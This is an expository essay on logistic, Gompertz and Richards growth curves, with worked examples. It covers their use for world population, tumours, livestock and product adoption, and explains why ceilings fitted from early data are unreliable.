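# Gompertz and other saturating growth curves, and whether they can describe long-run population and technology

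## Growth rates, ceilings and S-shaped curves

A saturating growth curve rises, slows and levels off at a finite value. Most of the familiar ones are S-shaped, because growth speeds up before it slows. Demographers have fitted such curves to national and world populations, and economists and engineers have fitted them to the spread of new products and the performance of machines. The two that come up most often are the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed in 1838 to describe human population, and the Gompertz curve, whose relative growth rate decays exponentially with time.

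World population looks like a good candidate for a saturating curve. It grew by 2.3% in 1963 and by 0.9% in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Population Growth*, and the UN expects the rate to fall just below zero by 2100. The use of many technologies levelled off once nearly everyone who wanted them had them. Whether a levelling curve describes the long run or only one period within it depends on how long the long run is and on what one takes the level to mean.

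### Growth rate and absolute increase

The growth rate is the proportional change per unit of time. A town that goes from 500 people to 510 in a year has a growth rate of 2% a year and an absolute increase of 10 people. The two can move in opposite directions. The world's growth rate peaked in 1963, when a little over 3 billion people were alive, but the number of people added each year kept rising for another quarter of a century. Statistics Times puts that peak at almost 93.7 million, in 1990. The Population Reference Bureau, using 2002 data, put it at about 87 million around the same year. Either number is less than 2% of the population at the time, which was just over 5 billion. The growth rate was lower than in 1963, but it applied to many more people.

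Exponential growth is growth at a constant rate. A population of 500 growing at 2% a year reaches 510 after one year and 520.2 after two. The yearly increase grows because each 2% applies to a larger number, and the population doubles every 35 years. Exponential growth can also be very slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" means fast. Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) gives an average growth rate of 0.04% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1700, which implies a doubling about every 1,700 years.

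In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to size, so a population of 250 growing at 1% a year would grow at 2% when it reached 500 and at 4% when it reached 1,000. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25, and the third 12.5. The infinite series of doublings adds up to exactly 100 years, so the formula reaches infinity in year 100. Because no real population can do that, any population on a hyperbolic curve has to leave it before the curve reaches infinity.

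### The logistic equation

The logistic curve comes from one equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the population, dN/dt is its absolute increase per unit of time, and K is the ceiling, where the curve levels off. The constant r is the growth rate the population would have if it were very small compared with K. N/K is the share of the ceiling already filled, so the bracket is the share still unfilled, and the growth rate at any moment is r times that share.

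Suppose a population follows a logistic curve with a maximum growth rate r of 4% a year and a ceiling K of 1,000. It grows at 3.6% a year when it reaches 100, 2% at 500 and 0.4% at 900, and it would stop growing at 1,000. The growth rate falls from the start, even while the curve is still getting steeper.

The absolute increase rises and then falls. It is 3.6 people a year at a size of 100, 10 at 500, and 3.6 again at 900. It is largest at the inflection point, after which the curve starts to flatten. On a logistic curve, this point always comes at half the ceiling. The annual increase in world population peaked around 1990, which is also an inflection point, but this does not show that world population follows a logistic curve or that its ceiling is twice the 1990 population.

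Solving the equation gives the size at any time t:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the time of the inflection point. With the numbers above, the population takes about 27 years to go from 100 to 250 and another 27 to reach 500. At the same intervals it then passes 750, 900 and 964, always nearing 1,000 and never quite arriving. Halving r to 2% stretches each interval to about 55 years. Doubling K doubles every size along the way and leaves the timing alone. In short, r sets the pace and K sets the scale.

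The logistic curve is symmetric about its midpoint, but saturating curves in general need not be. The Gompertz curve bends over earlier and approaches its ceiling more slowly. Elitzur (2022), in *A General Description of Growth Trends*, points out that most curves for the spread of innovations are asymmetric, usually with the longer arm at the top.

Multiplying out the bracket turns the right-hand side into rN − (r/K)N². Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, compares this equation with two related ones. Without the squared term, growth is exponential. If the squared term is positive instead of negative, growth reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, with r at 4%, an exponential population of 1,000 doubles in about 17 years. With a positive squared term and K still 1,000, the same starting population reaches infinity in that time.

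### Growth rate plotted against size

All of these curves can be compared on one diagram, with size on the horizontal axis and growth rate on the vertical axis. Exponential growth is a flat line because the rate is the same at every size. Hyperbolic growth is a rising line, and logistic growth is a falling line that meets the horizontal axis at the ceiling. A figure in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) plots the flat and rising lines together, and *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) adds the falling one.

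The table gives four points on each line, using the populations from the examples above. The yearly increase at each size is in brackets.

| Size | Exponential: flat line | Hyperbolic: rising line | Logistic: falling line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2% (5) | 1% (2.5) | 3% (7.5) |
| 500 | 2% (10) | 2% (10) | 2% (10) |
| 750 | 2% (15) | 3% (22.5) | 1% (7.5) |
| 1,000 | 2% (20) | 4% (40) | 0% (0) |

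At a size of 500, the three populations have the same growth rate and the same yearly increase, but one is about to level off while another is heading for infinity. They differ only in the slope of the line, so an observer needs data from several points in time to tell them apart.

A falling line also does not establish a ceiling unless it reaches zero. Elitzur uses a family of curves whose growth slows but never stops. In the simplest, the growth rate is r/(1 + N/500), where 500 is the size at which the rate falls to half its starting value, as in the logistic example. With r again at 4%, a population of 1,000 grows at 1.3% and a population of 2,000 at 0.8%. The absolute increase rises towards 20 a year, and the population has no upper limit. On the diagram, the line curves towards the axis but never touches it. Elitzur objects that choosing the logistic means assuming a limit before looking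 at the data. This seems right, and it applies equally to the Gompertz curve, which also has a built-in ceiling.

World population does not follow any single line on the diagram. *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026) plots the world's growth rate against its population for every year from 1800 to 2023. Up to 1949 the points rise, with a good deal of scatter. The 1950s show no clear pattern. From 1962 the points fall very close to a straight line, which accounts for 95% of the variation in the growth rate. A logistic curve cannot produce the rising part, because its growth rate only falls. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) similarly finds that the logistic equation describes small communities fairly well but fails for the long-run population of the Earth. A saturating curve can therefore describe world population,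 at most, since the early 1960s.

### Ceiling and carrying capacity

Many textbooks call K the carrying capacity, and Elitzur uses the term for the upper bound of any logistic curve, whatever quantity is growing. Ecologists use it more narrowly, and Bradshaw and colleagues define it as the number of individuals that an environment can sustain indefinitely from renewable resources. In this sense, calling a ceiling a carrying capacity is a claim that growth stops there because the environment can support no more individuals. A ceiling by itself is only the number at which a fitted curve goes flat. Anyone with a data series and a computer can calculate one without knowing why growth would stop there.

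"Carrying capacity" became a name for the top of the logistic curve fairly late. Sayre, in *The Genesis, History, and Limits of Carrying Capacity*, traces the phrase to shipping in the 1840s, when officials needed to measure how much cargo a steamboat could hold once its boilers had taken up much of the hull. By the 1880s writers were applying it to the number of sheep that a stretch of land could feed. Verhulst never used the term. Raymond Pearl, the American biologist who revived the logistic curve in the 1920s, and others of that time wrote of "an upper limit of growth". The ecologist Eugene Odum called the top of the curve the carrying capacity in a 1953 textbook. He also warned against "mere curve-fitting", since many equations produce an S-shaped curve. He argued that one needs evidence that the factors in an equation really do control the population before comparing it with data.

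Bradshaw and colleagues fitted a Ricker model, a straight-line regression of the growth rate on population size, to the data since 1962. Extending the line to zero growth gave a ceiling of 11.7 to 12.4 billion people, which they call the "Ricker carrying capacity". They say this exceeds the number the environment can sustain, which they estimate at about 2.5 billion, because people are living partly on stocks, such as fossil fuels, that do not renew themselves. In principle, a population could also level off well below the limit its environment would impose, if couples choose to have fewer children for reasons unconnected with land or food.

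The diagram cannot distinguish between these explanations, because when a quantity only ever grows, any change in its growth rate over time can look like an effect of size. Elitzur illustrates this with an island where someone introduces apple seeds. The trees multiply until they crowd one another and the growth rate drops. Ecologists call this density feedback, an effect of population size on the population's own growth. If instead the island's climate gets worse every year, the growth rate also drops, but because of the climate rather than the number of trees. The number of trees rises throughout in both cases, so a plot of growth rate against size slopes downwards in both.

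Elitzur argues that crowding is still the more likely explanation where a very simple function of size fits the data, as it does for the population of the United States, because a drifting environment would usually produce a messier pattern. This is a reasonable presumption but not much more. Fertility in many countries has fallen smoothly for decades as incomes and schooling rose, and a smooth fall over time during steady population growth will also look simple when plotted against size. Haubrock raises the same concern, objecting that the decline since 1960 fits the demographic transition, the historical change from high to low birth and death rates, and so does not reveal an ecological limit. Bradshaw (2026) rejects this objection.

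For technologies, the ceiling often has an obvious cause unrelated to an environment's resources. For example, the share of households that own a telephone cannot pass 100%. It is less obvious why the efficiency of a particular kind of engine should stop improving, so it is again unclear whether a fitted ceiling marks a physical limit or a temporary obstacle.

### How long the long run is

The long run usually means a few decades for a technology and fifty or a hundred years for a national population forecast. Estimates of the world's population go back to 10,000 BCE, when it was 4.5 million according to Yakovenko's data, compared with 8.06 billion in 2023. The span chosen can determine whether growth appears to be slowing or speeding up. The slowdown that began in 1963 has lasted some sixty years, about half of one per cent of the whole record, and growth was speeding up through most of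 the rest. According to Our World in Data, the population took nearly seven centuries to go from a quarter of a billion to half a billion, and 37 years, from 1950 to 1987, to go from 2.5 billion to 5 billion.

Projections raise a different difficulty. *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), projects that the world's population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and ease to 10.2 billion by 2100. On a chart that stops in 2100, this looks much like levelling off. The demographer Samir KC has extended a separate set of projections to 2300, as described in *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. In the central scenario, the population falls by only 2.4% between its peak around 2080 and 2100, then by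 58% over the following two centuries, to about 4.2 billion.

The later fall follows from an assumption that fertility settles in the long run at 1.75 children per woman, too few to replace the parents. The other scenarios give populations from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion in 2300. All of these numbers are very uncertain, but a saturating curve cannot fall after it levels off. One that closely matched the central scenario up to 2100 would be more than twice as high as that scenario in 2300.

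## The Gompertz equation and its two readings

### From a law of mortality to a growth curve

Benjamin Gompertz was a London actuary who wanted better survival probabilities for pricing annuities. In an 1825 paper to the Royal Society, he used life tables from Carlisle and Northampton to show that adult death rates rise exponentially with age. The pattern has held up well. *Deciphering death* (Kirkwood, 2015) cites a comparison of India in 1900, Mexico in 1940, Sweden in 1949 and the United States at three dates. In all of them, the death rate doubled about every eight years after age 40, although they differed greatly in how many people died young.

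Gompertz wrote the law in terms of survivors. In modern notation, the number of people still living at age x is K·h^(q^x), where K, h and q are constants, h lies between 0 and 1, and q is greater than 1. As x rises, q^x grows and the number of survivors falls. If q is between 0 and 1 instead, q^x shrinks and the number rises towards K. The proportional death rate in the survivor curve rises exponentially with age. The growth curve is the survivor curve reversed, so its proportional growth rate falls exponentially.

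This drew little attention for a century. *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach* (Tjørve and Tjørve, 2017) traces the curve's first uses for growth to business forecasters, who fitted it to tobacco sales, railway traffic and the demand for cars in the 1920s. The geneticist Sewall Wright suggested it for living things in a 1926 book review, and F. A. Davidson was probably the first to apply it to biological data, fitting it to the weight of Jersey cows in 1928. None of them had a reason to expect a formula for human deaths to fit the growth of cattle. According to *Biological and statistical interpretation of size-at-age, mixed-effects models of growth*, biologists adopted the curve because it fitted many species and looked for meanings for its constants afterwards.

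Winsor (1932), in *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve*, expected the curve to approximate the data well whenever growth has its inflection point at 35 to 40% of its final total. But he saw no particular reason to expect a "wider range of fitting power" than that of any other S-shaped curve with three constants. The logistic, which also has three, always has its inflection point at half the final total, and the asymmetry of the Gompertz is just as fixed. A curve with adjustable asymmetry needs at least four constants. A good Gompertz fit is therefore evidence that a series had its inflection point a bit more than a third of the way up, but it does not show why.

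### Deriving the curve

Suppose the growth rate starts at g₀ and decays by the same proportion every year:

g(t) = g₀e^(−ct)

The constant c is the speed of the decay. If c is 2% a year, the growth rate falls by about 2% of its current value each year and halves every 35 years. So a growth rate of 3% a year would be 1.5% after 35 years and 0.75% after 70.

The growth rate of N is the same thing as the yearly change in its natural logarithm, ln N. Adding up those changes from the start to time t gives

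ln N(t) = ln N₀ + (g₀/c)(1 − e^(−ct))

where N₀ is the starting size. As time passes, e^(−ct) shrinks to nothing and ln N approaches ln N₀ + g₀/c. The ceiling is therefore K = N₀ exp(g₀/c), where exp(x) is another way of writing e^x. Writing b for g₀/c turns the equation into its usual form:

N(t) = K exp(−b e^(−ct))

There is nothing special about the starting date. One could start the clock in any later year, using that year's size and growth rate, and get the same ceiling. So at every moment

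K = N exp(g/c)

with N the current size and g the current growth rate. A forecaster who knows how large something is, how fast it is growing and how quickly that growth is fading can read off the ceiling, though errors in g or c grow large because they sit in an exponent.

Solving the last formula for g gives g = c ln(K/N), and multiplying by N gives the absolute increase:

dN/dt = cN ln(K/N)

Growth now depends only on size, not on time. The growth rate falls linearly as ln N rises, so each doubling of size lowers it by the same amount, about 1.4 percentage points when c is 2%.

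The inflection point is where dN/dt = cN ln(K/N) is largest. The derivative of this expression with respect to N is c(ln(K/N) − 1), which is zero when ln(K/N) = 1, or N = K/e. This is about 37% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic. At that point the proportional growth rate is c.

If a population of 100 is initially growing by 3% a year and c is 2%, then g₀/c is 1.5 and the ceiling is 100 × e^1.5, or about 448. The table compares this Gompertz curve with a logistic curve that has the same starting population, initial growth rate and ceiling.

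| Year | Gompertz: size | Gompertz: growth rate | Logistic: size | Logistic: growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% | 100 | 3.0% |
| 25 | 180 | 1.8% | 193 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 258 | 1.1% | 298 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 366 | 0.4% | 417 | 0.3% |
| 150 | 416 | 0.15% | 443 | 0.04% |

The Gompertz population reaches its inflection point in year 20, at a size of 165, and the logistic population reaches its own in year 32, at 224. The logistic population gets within 5% of the ceiling after 109 years, and the Gompertz population after 169. The ceiling formula can be checked against any row. In year 50, for instance, 258 × exp(1.1/2) gives 447, which matches the ceiling of 448 apart from rounding.

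Estrada and Bartesaghi (2021), in *From networked SIS model to the Gompertz function*, list it as an advantage of the Gompertz curve that it reaches its ceiling earlier than the logistic. This result depends on how they match the two curves. They give both the same starting value, ceiling and constant of 0.16, which is c in the Gompertz equation and r in the logistic. The Gompertz curve therefore starts growing at 33% per unit of time and the logistic at 14%. If the initial growth rates were equal instead, the Gompertz curve would reach the ceiling later than the logistic.

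### Size or elapsed time

The derivation produced two expressions for the growth rate, g₀e^(−ct) and c ln(K/N). They agree in every year for one undisturbed population, but they imply different causes for the slowdown. The growth rate falls with time in the first, whatever the population's size, and with size in the second, whatever the date. Among Elitzur's apple trees, crowding slows growth as the population gets larger, while the worsening climate slows it as time passes.

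The two readings give different predictions if the starting population changes. Suppose it had been 200 in year 0 instead of 100. If the slowdown depends on size, the population would have grown by only 1.6% in the first year, reached 333 after 50 years and levelled off at 448 as before. If the slowdown depends on elapsed time, growth would still have started at 3%, and every later figure would be twice the original, with 516 after 50 years and a ceiling of 896. On this second reading, K is the current size multiplied by the growth factor still to come as the rate declines toward zero, not an outside limit.

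A shock would also distinguish the two readings. Suppose the original population reaches 258 in year 50 and then loses half its members. Under a size brake, the growth rate jumps from 1.1% to 2.5% and the population climbs back towards 448. Under a time brake, the loss leaves the growth rate at 1.1% and lowers the ceiling to 224.

Or suppose that in year 50 an invention restores the growth rate to 3%, after which it fades at the old pace. The population then approaches 258 × e^1.5, or about 1,157. If the brake is size, the invention raised the ceiling from 448 to 1,157, whereas if the brake is time, it only restarted the fading from 3%. Both readings give the same numbers, but the first makes the environment sound much more like the cause.

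Infinitely many differential equations, not just two, correspond to any growth curve, as *More on the growth equations* points out in criticising authors who present "the" equation for each curve. The two expressions for the growth rate are equal along the original path, so any weighted average of them also produces that path. With equal weights, a population starting at 100 follows the Gompertz curve exactly to 448. That path gives no indication that, under the same equation, a population starting at 200 would pass 448 after about 77 years, peak near 486 and then fall back towards 448.

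Researchers often choose between these readings unintentionally, by how they write the formula. Tjørve and Tjørve sort the published versions by how the curve responds to a change in starting size. In the version by Larry Norton, a cancer researcher, the ceiling stays fixed and the curve shifts in time. In Anna Kane Laird's version, the usual one in cancer research, the whole curve stretches vertically, including the ceiling. Tjørve and Tjørve treat the choice mainly as a matter of convenience, and they count the lack of a separate constant for the ceiling as a weakness of Laird's version. They are right when the aim is to describe a single series, because both versions give the same curve. But if the brake depends on time, a formula without an independent ceiling represents the growth more faithfully.

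Epidemic forecasters make the same choice. *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations* combines several models of an outbreak. Its Gompertz model has a growth rate that decays as e^(−bt) and no constant for the final size of the epidemic, while its Richards model, a generalised logistic, includes that constant. If both predict that an outbreak will stop at 50,000 cases, that number governs growth from the first day in the Richards model, but in the Gompertz model it is only a result of the decaying growth rate.

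Either reading can be reasonable. *Analysis of Growth Equations*, Zeide's study of plant growth, describes how environmental resistance and ageing hold back a tendency towards unlimited increase. Ageing depends on time, whereas environmental resistance may depend on a tree's size.

### The Richards family and very small sizes

The Richards curve adds a fourth constant, β, to the logistic:

g = r(1 − (N/K)^β)

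With β at 1 this is the logistic equation. As β shrinks towards 0, the growth rate approaches c ln(K/N) if r rises so that r × β stays equal to c. In the worked example, where c is 2%, K is 448 and N is 100, the growth rate is 1.55% with β at 1, 2.8% with β at 0.1 and 2.98% with β at 0.01, compared with 3% for the Gompertz equation. No value of β gives the Gompertz equation exactly, so Tjørve and Tjørve call it a limiting case of the family.

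The inflection point moves with β. It lies at 50% of the ceiling for the logistic, 44% when β is 0.5, and 37% in the Gompertz limit. It drops to 30% for another member of the family, which Ludwig von Bertalanffy derived from ideas about metabolism and which has β = −1/3 and a negative r. Winsor said that adjustable asymmetry would take a fourth constant. β is that constant, and it must be estimated from the same data as the other three.

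A logistic growth rate never exceeds r, which is 3.9% in the worked example, but the Gompertz rate, c ln(K/N), rises without limit as size approaches zero. It is 3% at a size of 100, 4.4% at 50 and 12% at 1. Elitzur's general theory of slowing growth requires a finite growth rate at that limit, so it excludes a Gompertz curve in which size slows growth.

This hardly matters for a country, since nobody extrapolates a census series back to one inhabitant, but tumour researchers do something similar. Laird (1965), in *Dynamics of Tumour Growth*, extended the growth curves of animal tumours back to one cell to compute when each tumour would have begun and how fast it would have been growing then. A tumour with a ceiling of ten billion cells and a c of 10% a day would have a growth rate of 230% a day at one cell, which means doubling every seven hours. Mammalian cells ordinarily take much longer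 to divide, so a curve that fits the visible tumour can be badly wrong about its first weeks.

One remedy is to cap the growth rate. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* uses a "bounded Gompertz" for solid tumours, because experiments showed no runaway growth at small sizes. The capped curve is exponential until the tumour reaches 1/e of its final size, then follows the Gompertz equation. In the worked example, the population would grow at a steady 2% until it reached 165, instead of starting at 3%.

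Making the growth rate fall with elapsed time avoids part of the problem. A population of 1 starts growing at 3% like any other, because its size has no effect on the rate. The problem returns only when the formula is extended back before the starting date. A hundred years earlier, it gives a growth rate of 22%.

### Proposed mechanisms

Most of the work on why the Gompertz curve should hold has been on tumours. Laird showed that the curve described a variety of tumours in mice, rats and rabbits. She suggested that nearly all the cells keep dividing, but that the average time between divisions lengthens exponentially. *Understanding the effect of measurement time on drug characterization* gives another account, in which only some of the cells divide, at roughly the same rate as in early growth. *A Review of Mixed-Effects Models of Tumor Growth* relates the constant that governs the slowdown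 to the natural death of tumour cells.

If a tumour's growth rate has fallen to a third of its initial value, then on Laird's account every cell now takes three times as long to divide. On the second account, a third of the cells divide as fast as before and the rest have stopped. On the third, all the cells could be dividing at the original rate, with deaths cancelling two thirds of the gain. The three tumours can have the same growth curve, but a drug that attacks dividing cells might work well on one and poorly on another.

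None of the three explains why the slowdown should be exponential. They move the exponential from the tumour to its cells, which leaves open why division times, or the share of dividing cells, should follow that pattern. Estrada and Bartesaghi credit Frenzen and Murray with a justification based on two models of how cells mature, in which growth approaches a Gompertz curve after a long time. Monsiváis-Alonso (2006), in *Simulations in Statistical Physics and Biology*, still doubted that anyone had convincingly explained why the curve works so well for tumours. She thought tying its constants to the biology would be extremely valuable for prediction.

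Estrada and Bartesaghi's own mechanism is the spread of an infection through a network of contacts. They start with a standard model in which infected people pass the disease to their contacts, recover, and can catch it again. This model produces a logistic curve if everyone mixes with everyone. The equations are harder to solve on a network, so Estrada and Bartesaghi replace them with simpler ones that always overstate the infection. Under the simpler equations, each person's chance of being uninfected follows a Gompertz curve at late times.

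The result holds only when the disease spreads slowly enough, relative to recovery, for the outbreak to die out, so the rising Gompertz curve describes people recovering as an outbreak fades, under a pessimistic approximation. The result gives no reason to expect a growing epidemic, or a product that is catching on, to follow the same curve. Estrada and Bartesaghi do cite evidence that the Gompertz fits better than the logistic for more than 100 plant diseases and for COVID-19, but that evidence is about fit, so Winsor's point applies to it.

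Alternatively, a Gompertz curve may be the sum of several processes. Rządkowski (2024), in *Approximation of the Gompertz function with a multilogistic function*, closely matched a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100,000 by combining three logistic curves. The main one rises to about 88,000, a second rises to about 23,000 with its midpoint some 17 time steps later, and a third, centred earlier than both, subtracts about 11,000. The sum stays within 525 of the Gompertz curve, or about half a per cent of the ceiling.

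Rządkowski offers a business interpretation in which the main wave is a new product spreading in good conditions, the negative wave is competitors trying to keep it out, and the late wave is a boost after they fail. This interpretation is untested, since the calculation used a mathematical curve and no sales figures. The close match is also unsurprising, because three logistics have nine adjustable constants and the Gompertz has only three. The calculation is more useful as a caution about Gompertz fits. If a few overlapping waves can closely resemble one Gompertz curve, then a good fit does not establish a single process with a single ceiling, and a further wave could carry the total past the fitted ceiling.

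The best evidence for a size brake comes from animals. Emmans and Gous (2026), in *Gompertz*, argue that the curve is a biological law for the growth of birds and mammals. They start from an equation that Pütter published in 1920, in which growth is the difference between the building up and the breaking down of tissue, each proportional to some power of body weight. If both powers are 1, growth is exponential. In 2019, Kühleitner and colleagues multiplied the breakdown term by the logarithm of weight, which gives the Gompertz equation when both powers are 1. This is a weak derivation, because it assumes the logarithm that distinguishes the Gompertz equation from exponential growth.

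Their data are much stronger. They estimated the Gompertz constants for sheep from weights after birth, and the same curve also described the weights before birth. Together, the weights ran from 0.07 to 93 kilograms, a range of about 1,300-fold. Von Bertalanffy's curve and a newer model by West and colleagues also matched the weights after birth very well, but both failed when extended back into the pregnancy, and the West model implied that a sheep weighs 13 kilograms at conception. Data on male chickens over a nearly 200-fold range also supported the Gompertz curve. The chickens' growth rate fell in a straight line against the logarithm of weight, whereas the logistic and the other two models predict curves.

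There are two reasons for caution. First, Emmans and Gous apply the law only where the environment does not limit an animal's growth, and they attribute some of the cases where another curve fits better to poor conditions. They may well be right, but this makes the law harder to refute. In 1968, Ricklefs classed 81 of 105 data sets on wild birds as logistic and only 21 as Gompertz. Second, a well-fed animal gets older and heavier together, so even data covering a wide range of weights cannot show whether growth slows with size or with time. An interruption in growth could distinguish the two. Emmans and Gous plot a 1966 experiment in which some birds had their growth held back for about six months before normal feeding resumed. In their equation, such a bird resumes growing at the rate its weight implies, whatever its age. If growth slowed with elapsed time instead, the lost months would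 leave the bird permanently small.

An animal's ceiling is a mature weight that depends on its genes and that breeders can change, whereas a national population or a technology has no inherited size to grow into. Emmans and Gous warn that three-constant curves are difficult to tell apart over a small range. Their sheep grew 1,300-fold, but world population has grown only about two and a half times since its growth rate began to fall in 1963.

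## Why a ceiling is hard to estimate before growth slows

When data cover only a narrow range of sizes, it is hard to tell a Gompertz curve from other candidate curves. It is also hard to estimate the ceiling, even if the curve is known to be a Gompertz. The table shows three Gompertz populations that start at 100 and at first grow by 3% a year. They differ only in c, the speed at which the growth rate decays. The last column adds a population that keeps growing at 3%.

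| Year | c = 1.5% | c = 2% | c = 3% | No slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 132 | 131 | 130 | 135 |
| 20 | 168 | 164 | 157 | 182 |
| 40 | 247 | 228 | 201 | 332 |
| 100 | 473 | 366 | 259 | 2,009 |
| Ceiling | 739 | 448 | 272 | none |

After ten years the three slowing populations are within 2% of one another, but the highest ceiling is 2.7 times the lowest.

The formula K = N exp(g/c), which gives the ceiling from the current size and growth rate, shows why. By year 10 the growth rates have fallen to 2.6%, 2.5% and 2.2%, which is not much of a spread. Dividing each by its own c gives 1.72, 1.23 and 0.74, and raising e to those powers gives 5.6, 3.4 and 2.1. Those are the multiples by which the populations still have to grow. Nearly all the difference comes from c, and c affects the sizes very slowly. In the early years, ln N is close to

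ln N₀ + g₀t − g₀ct²/2

Over ten years the middle term adds 0.30, whatever c is. Only the last term contains c. When c is 2%, that term subtracts 0.03, which lowers the population by about 3%. The term grows with the square of time, so it is roughly four times as large after 20 years.

Small errors in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Suppose someone measures the population with a c of 2% in years 0, 5 and 10. Exact readings, of about 100, 115.3 and 131.2, give the correct ceiling of 448. If the last reading is 1% too low, the Gompertz curve through the three points levels off at 237. If it is 1% too high, the curve levels off at about 27,000. If it is 1.5% too high, the growth rate appears to be rising, and the data give no ceiling. An error of 1% would be a good result for many censuses.

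### Slowing that has not started to show

Early data on a logistic curve contain even less information about the ceiling. The growth rate is r(1 − N/K), so it is almost exactly r when N is a small fraction of K. Suppose two populations start at 100 with r at 4%, one with a ceiling of 10,000 and the other with a ceiling of 100,000. After 17 years they stand at 195 and 197, and after 50 years they are only 6% apart. While the population doubles from 100 to 200, the growth rate falls from 3.96% to 3.92% with the lower ceiling and from 3.996% to 3.992% with the higher one. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a forum post, describes the task as telling apart two exponentials with nearly the same rate.

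A Gompertz curve's ceiling is a little easier to estimate early than a logistic curve's, because the Gompertz growth rate falls by the same proportion every year from the start. But this helps only if the series really follows a Gompertz curve. A forecaster who fits one to early logistic data will mistake noise for a slowdown.

The post then describes a more serious difficulty. Three exact readings would determine a logistic curve completely, but better data would solve the problem only if the slowing has the logistic form. The post compares several curves that start out almost identically but have very different ceilings. In some the slowing begins gently, in others strongly, and in one there is none until late.

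In the Richards curve, a population N grows at a rate of r(1 − (N/K)^β), where r is the maximum rate and K is the ceiling. Suppose a population of 1,000 is growing at 3.96% a year and its maximum rate is known to be 4%. It has lost 1% of its maximum rate, so (N/K)^β is 0.01. The ceiling is then 100,000 if β is 1 (the logistic case), 10,000 if β is 2, about 3,200 if β is 4, and 10 million if β is 0.5. The early data don't determine β, so the same measurement is consistent with all of these ceilings.

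The ceiling may be even harder to estimate for new products. Their early buyers are enthusiasts, and the post argues that if the rest of the public behaves differently, early sales provide no information about where sales will stop.

### Which points decide the fit

With more than three readings, a curve will usually miss most of them, so the forecaster chooses the constants that minimize the total error, usually the sum of the squared errors. Those constants, including the ceiling, depend on whether errors are measured in absolute numbers or on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to measuring them in per cent.

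Suppose a curve is off by 2% when the population is 100 and again when it is 400. The errors are 2 people and 8 people, which become 4 and 64 when squared, so a least-squares fit to the absolute numbers counts the later error sixteen times as much. A fit to the logarithms counts them equally. In a growing series the largest values are also the latest, so they largely determine an absolute fit, and a few bad recent years can lower the estimated ceiling. A logarithmic fit gives those years less weight, but a careless census from a century ago can then shift the curve as much as last year's figures.

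It is better to fit a curve to logarithms when errors are roughly proportional to size, as when a census misses a certain percentage of people, and to absolute numbers when errors stay about the same size. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted the logarithm of COVID-19 cases in Spain because a linear scale would have given the later days too much weight.

Forecasters can also set the weights by hand. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) estimated that he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves in 22 years. In his experience, every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling, and noisy data make this worse. He therefore tried several sets of weights and kept the highest ceiling "within reason", which usually came from weighting the recent points heavily. This may well correct the bias on average, but it also makes the published ceiling partly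 the forecaster's choice, and a reader who sees only the final curve cannot tell how much that choice affected it.

Ideally, each data point would be weighted according to its known uncertainty, but Modis found that these uncertainties were seldom available. When he revisited his curve for AIDS victims in the United States ten years later, some of the old figures had changed by up to 80%.

### A good fit as evidence for a mechanism

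Modis argued that if data closely follow a large section of an S-curve, one can infer logistic growth from the fit alone. He added that a forecaster should feel more confident after identifying something that multiplies and competes for a limited resource.

The mathematician William Feller had tested this kind of inference long before. In *On the logistic law of growth and its empirical verifications in biology*, Feller (1940) fitted the logistic and several other S-shaped functions, picked at random, to S-shaped data from an experiment and ranked them by the usual measure of fit. The logistic came last, according to *An Investigation of the Logistic Model of Population Growth* (Winley, 2011). Feller concluded that agreement with observed growth adds no significant evidence for the logistic beyond the plausibility of the reasoning behind it.

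One data set is a small sample, and a different one might have put the logistic first. This hardly weakens the argument, which needs only that functions chosen without any theory can do as well. Wolfram's *Comparison of Six Sigmoid Growth Curve Models* lets users generate data from one S-curve and fit it with another. Its six curves, which include the Gompertz and the logistic, have three constants each, and most of them fit about equally well whichever one produced the data. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Pearl Verhulst logistic process* notes that the population of the United States closely followed a logistic curve from 1790 to 1920, even though the assumptions behind the equation do not hold in that case. It adds that such successes wrongly gave the curve the standing of a universal law.

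A good fit does not show that a growth curve is the right one, because many other curves can fit the same data. It rules out curves of a very different shape, such as a straight line, but when the data stop early, the curves that still fit can have quite different ceilings.

### How much of the curve one needs

Simulation can measure the error in an estimated ceiling, because the true ceiling is known in advance. Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, reported some 35,000 fits from work with Alain Debecker. They generated logistic data, added errors, fitted a logistic curve to part of the data and compared the fitted constants with the true ones. Their look-up tables give the uncertainty of each constant for a given length of history and a given error in the data.

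Debecker and Modis's rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. An estimate of 1,000 made halfway up the curve therefore implies a range of about 800 to 1,200. Modis later quoted the same 20% with 95% confidence. He also warned that "±10%" given without a confidence level usually refers to 68% confidence, so about one forecast in three falls outside it.

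These errors are a best case, because the simulated data were logistic and the tables leave out the chance that the real curve is something else. The rule is also hard to apply, since a forecaster who does not know the ceiling cannot tell whether half the curve is in view. The forecaster can only judge by the fitted ceiling, and if that tends to be too low, as Modis believed, the series will look further along than it is.

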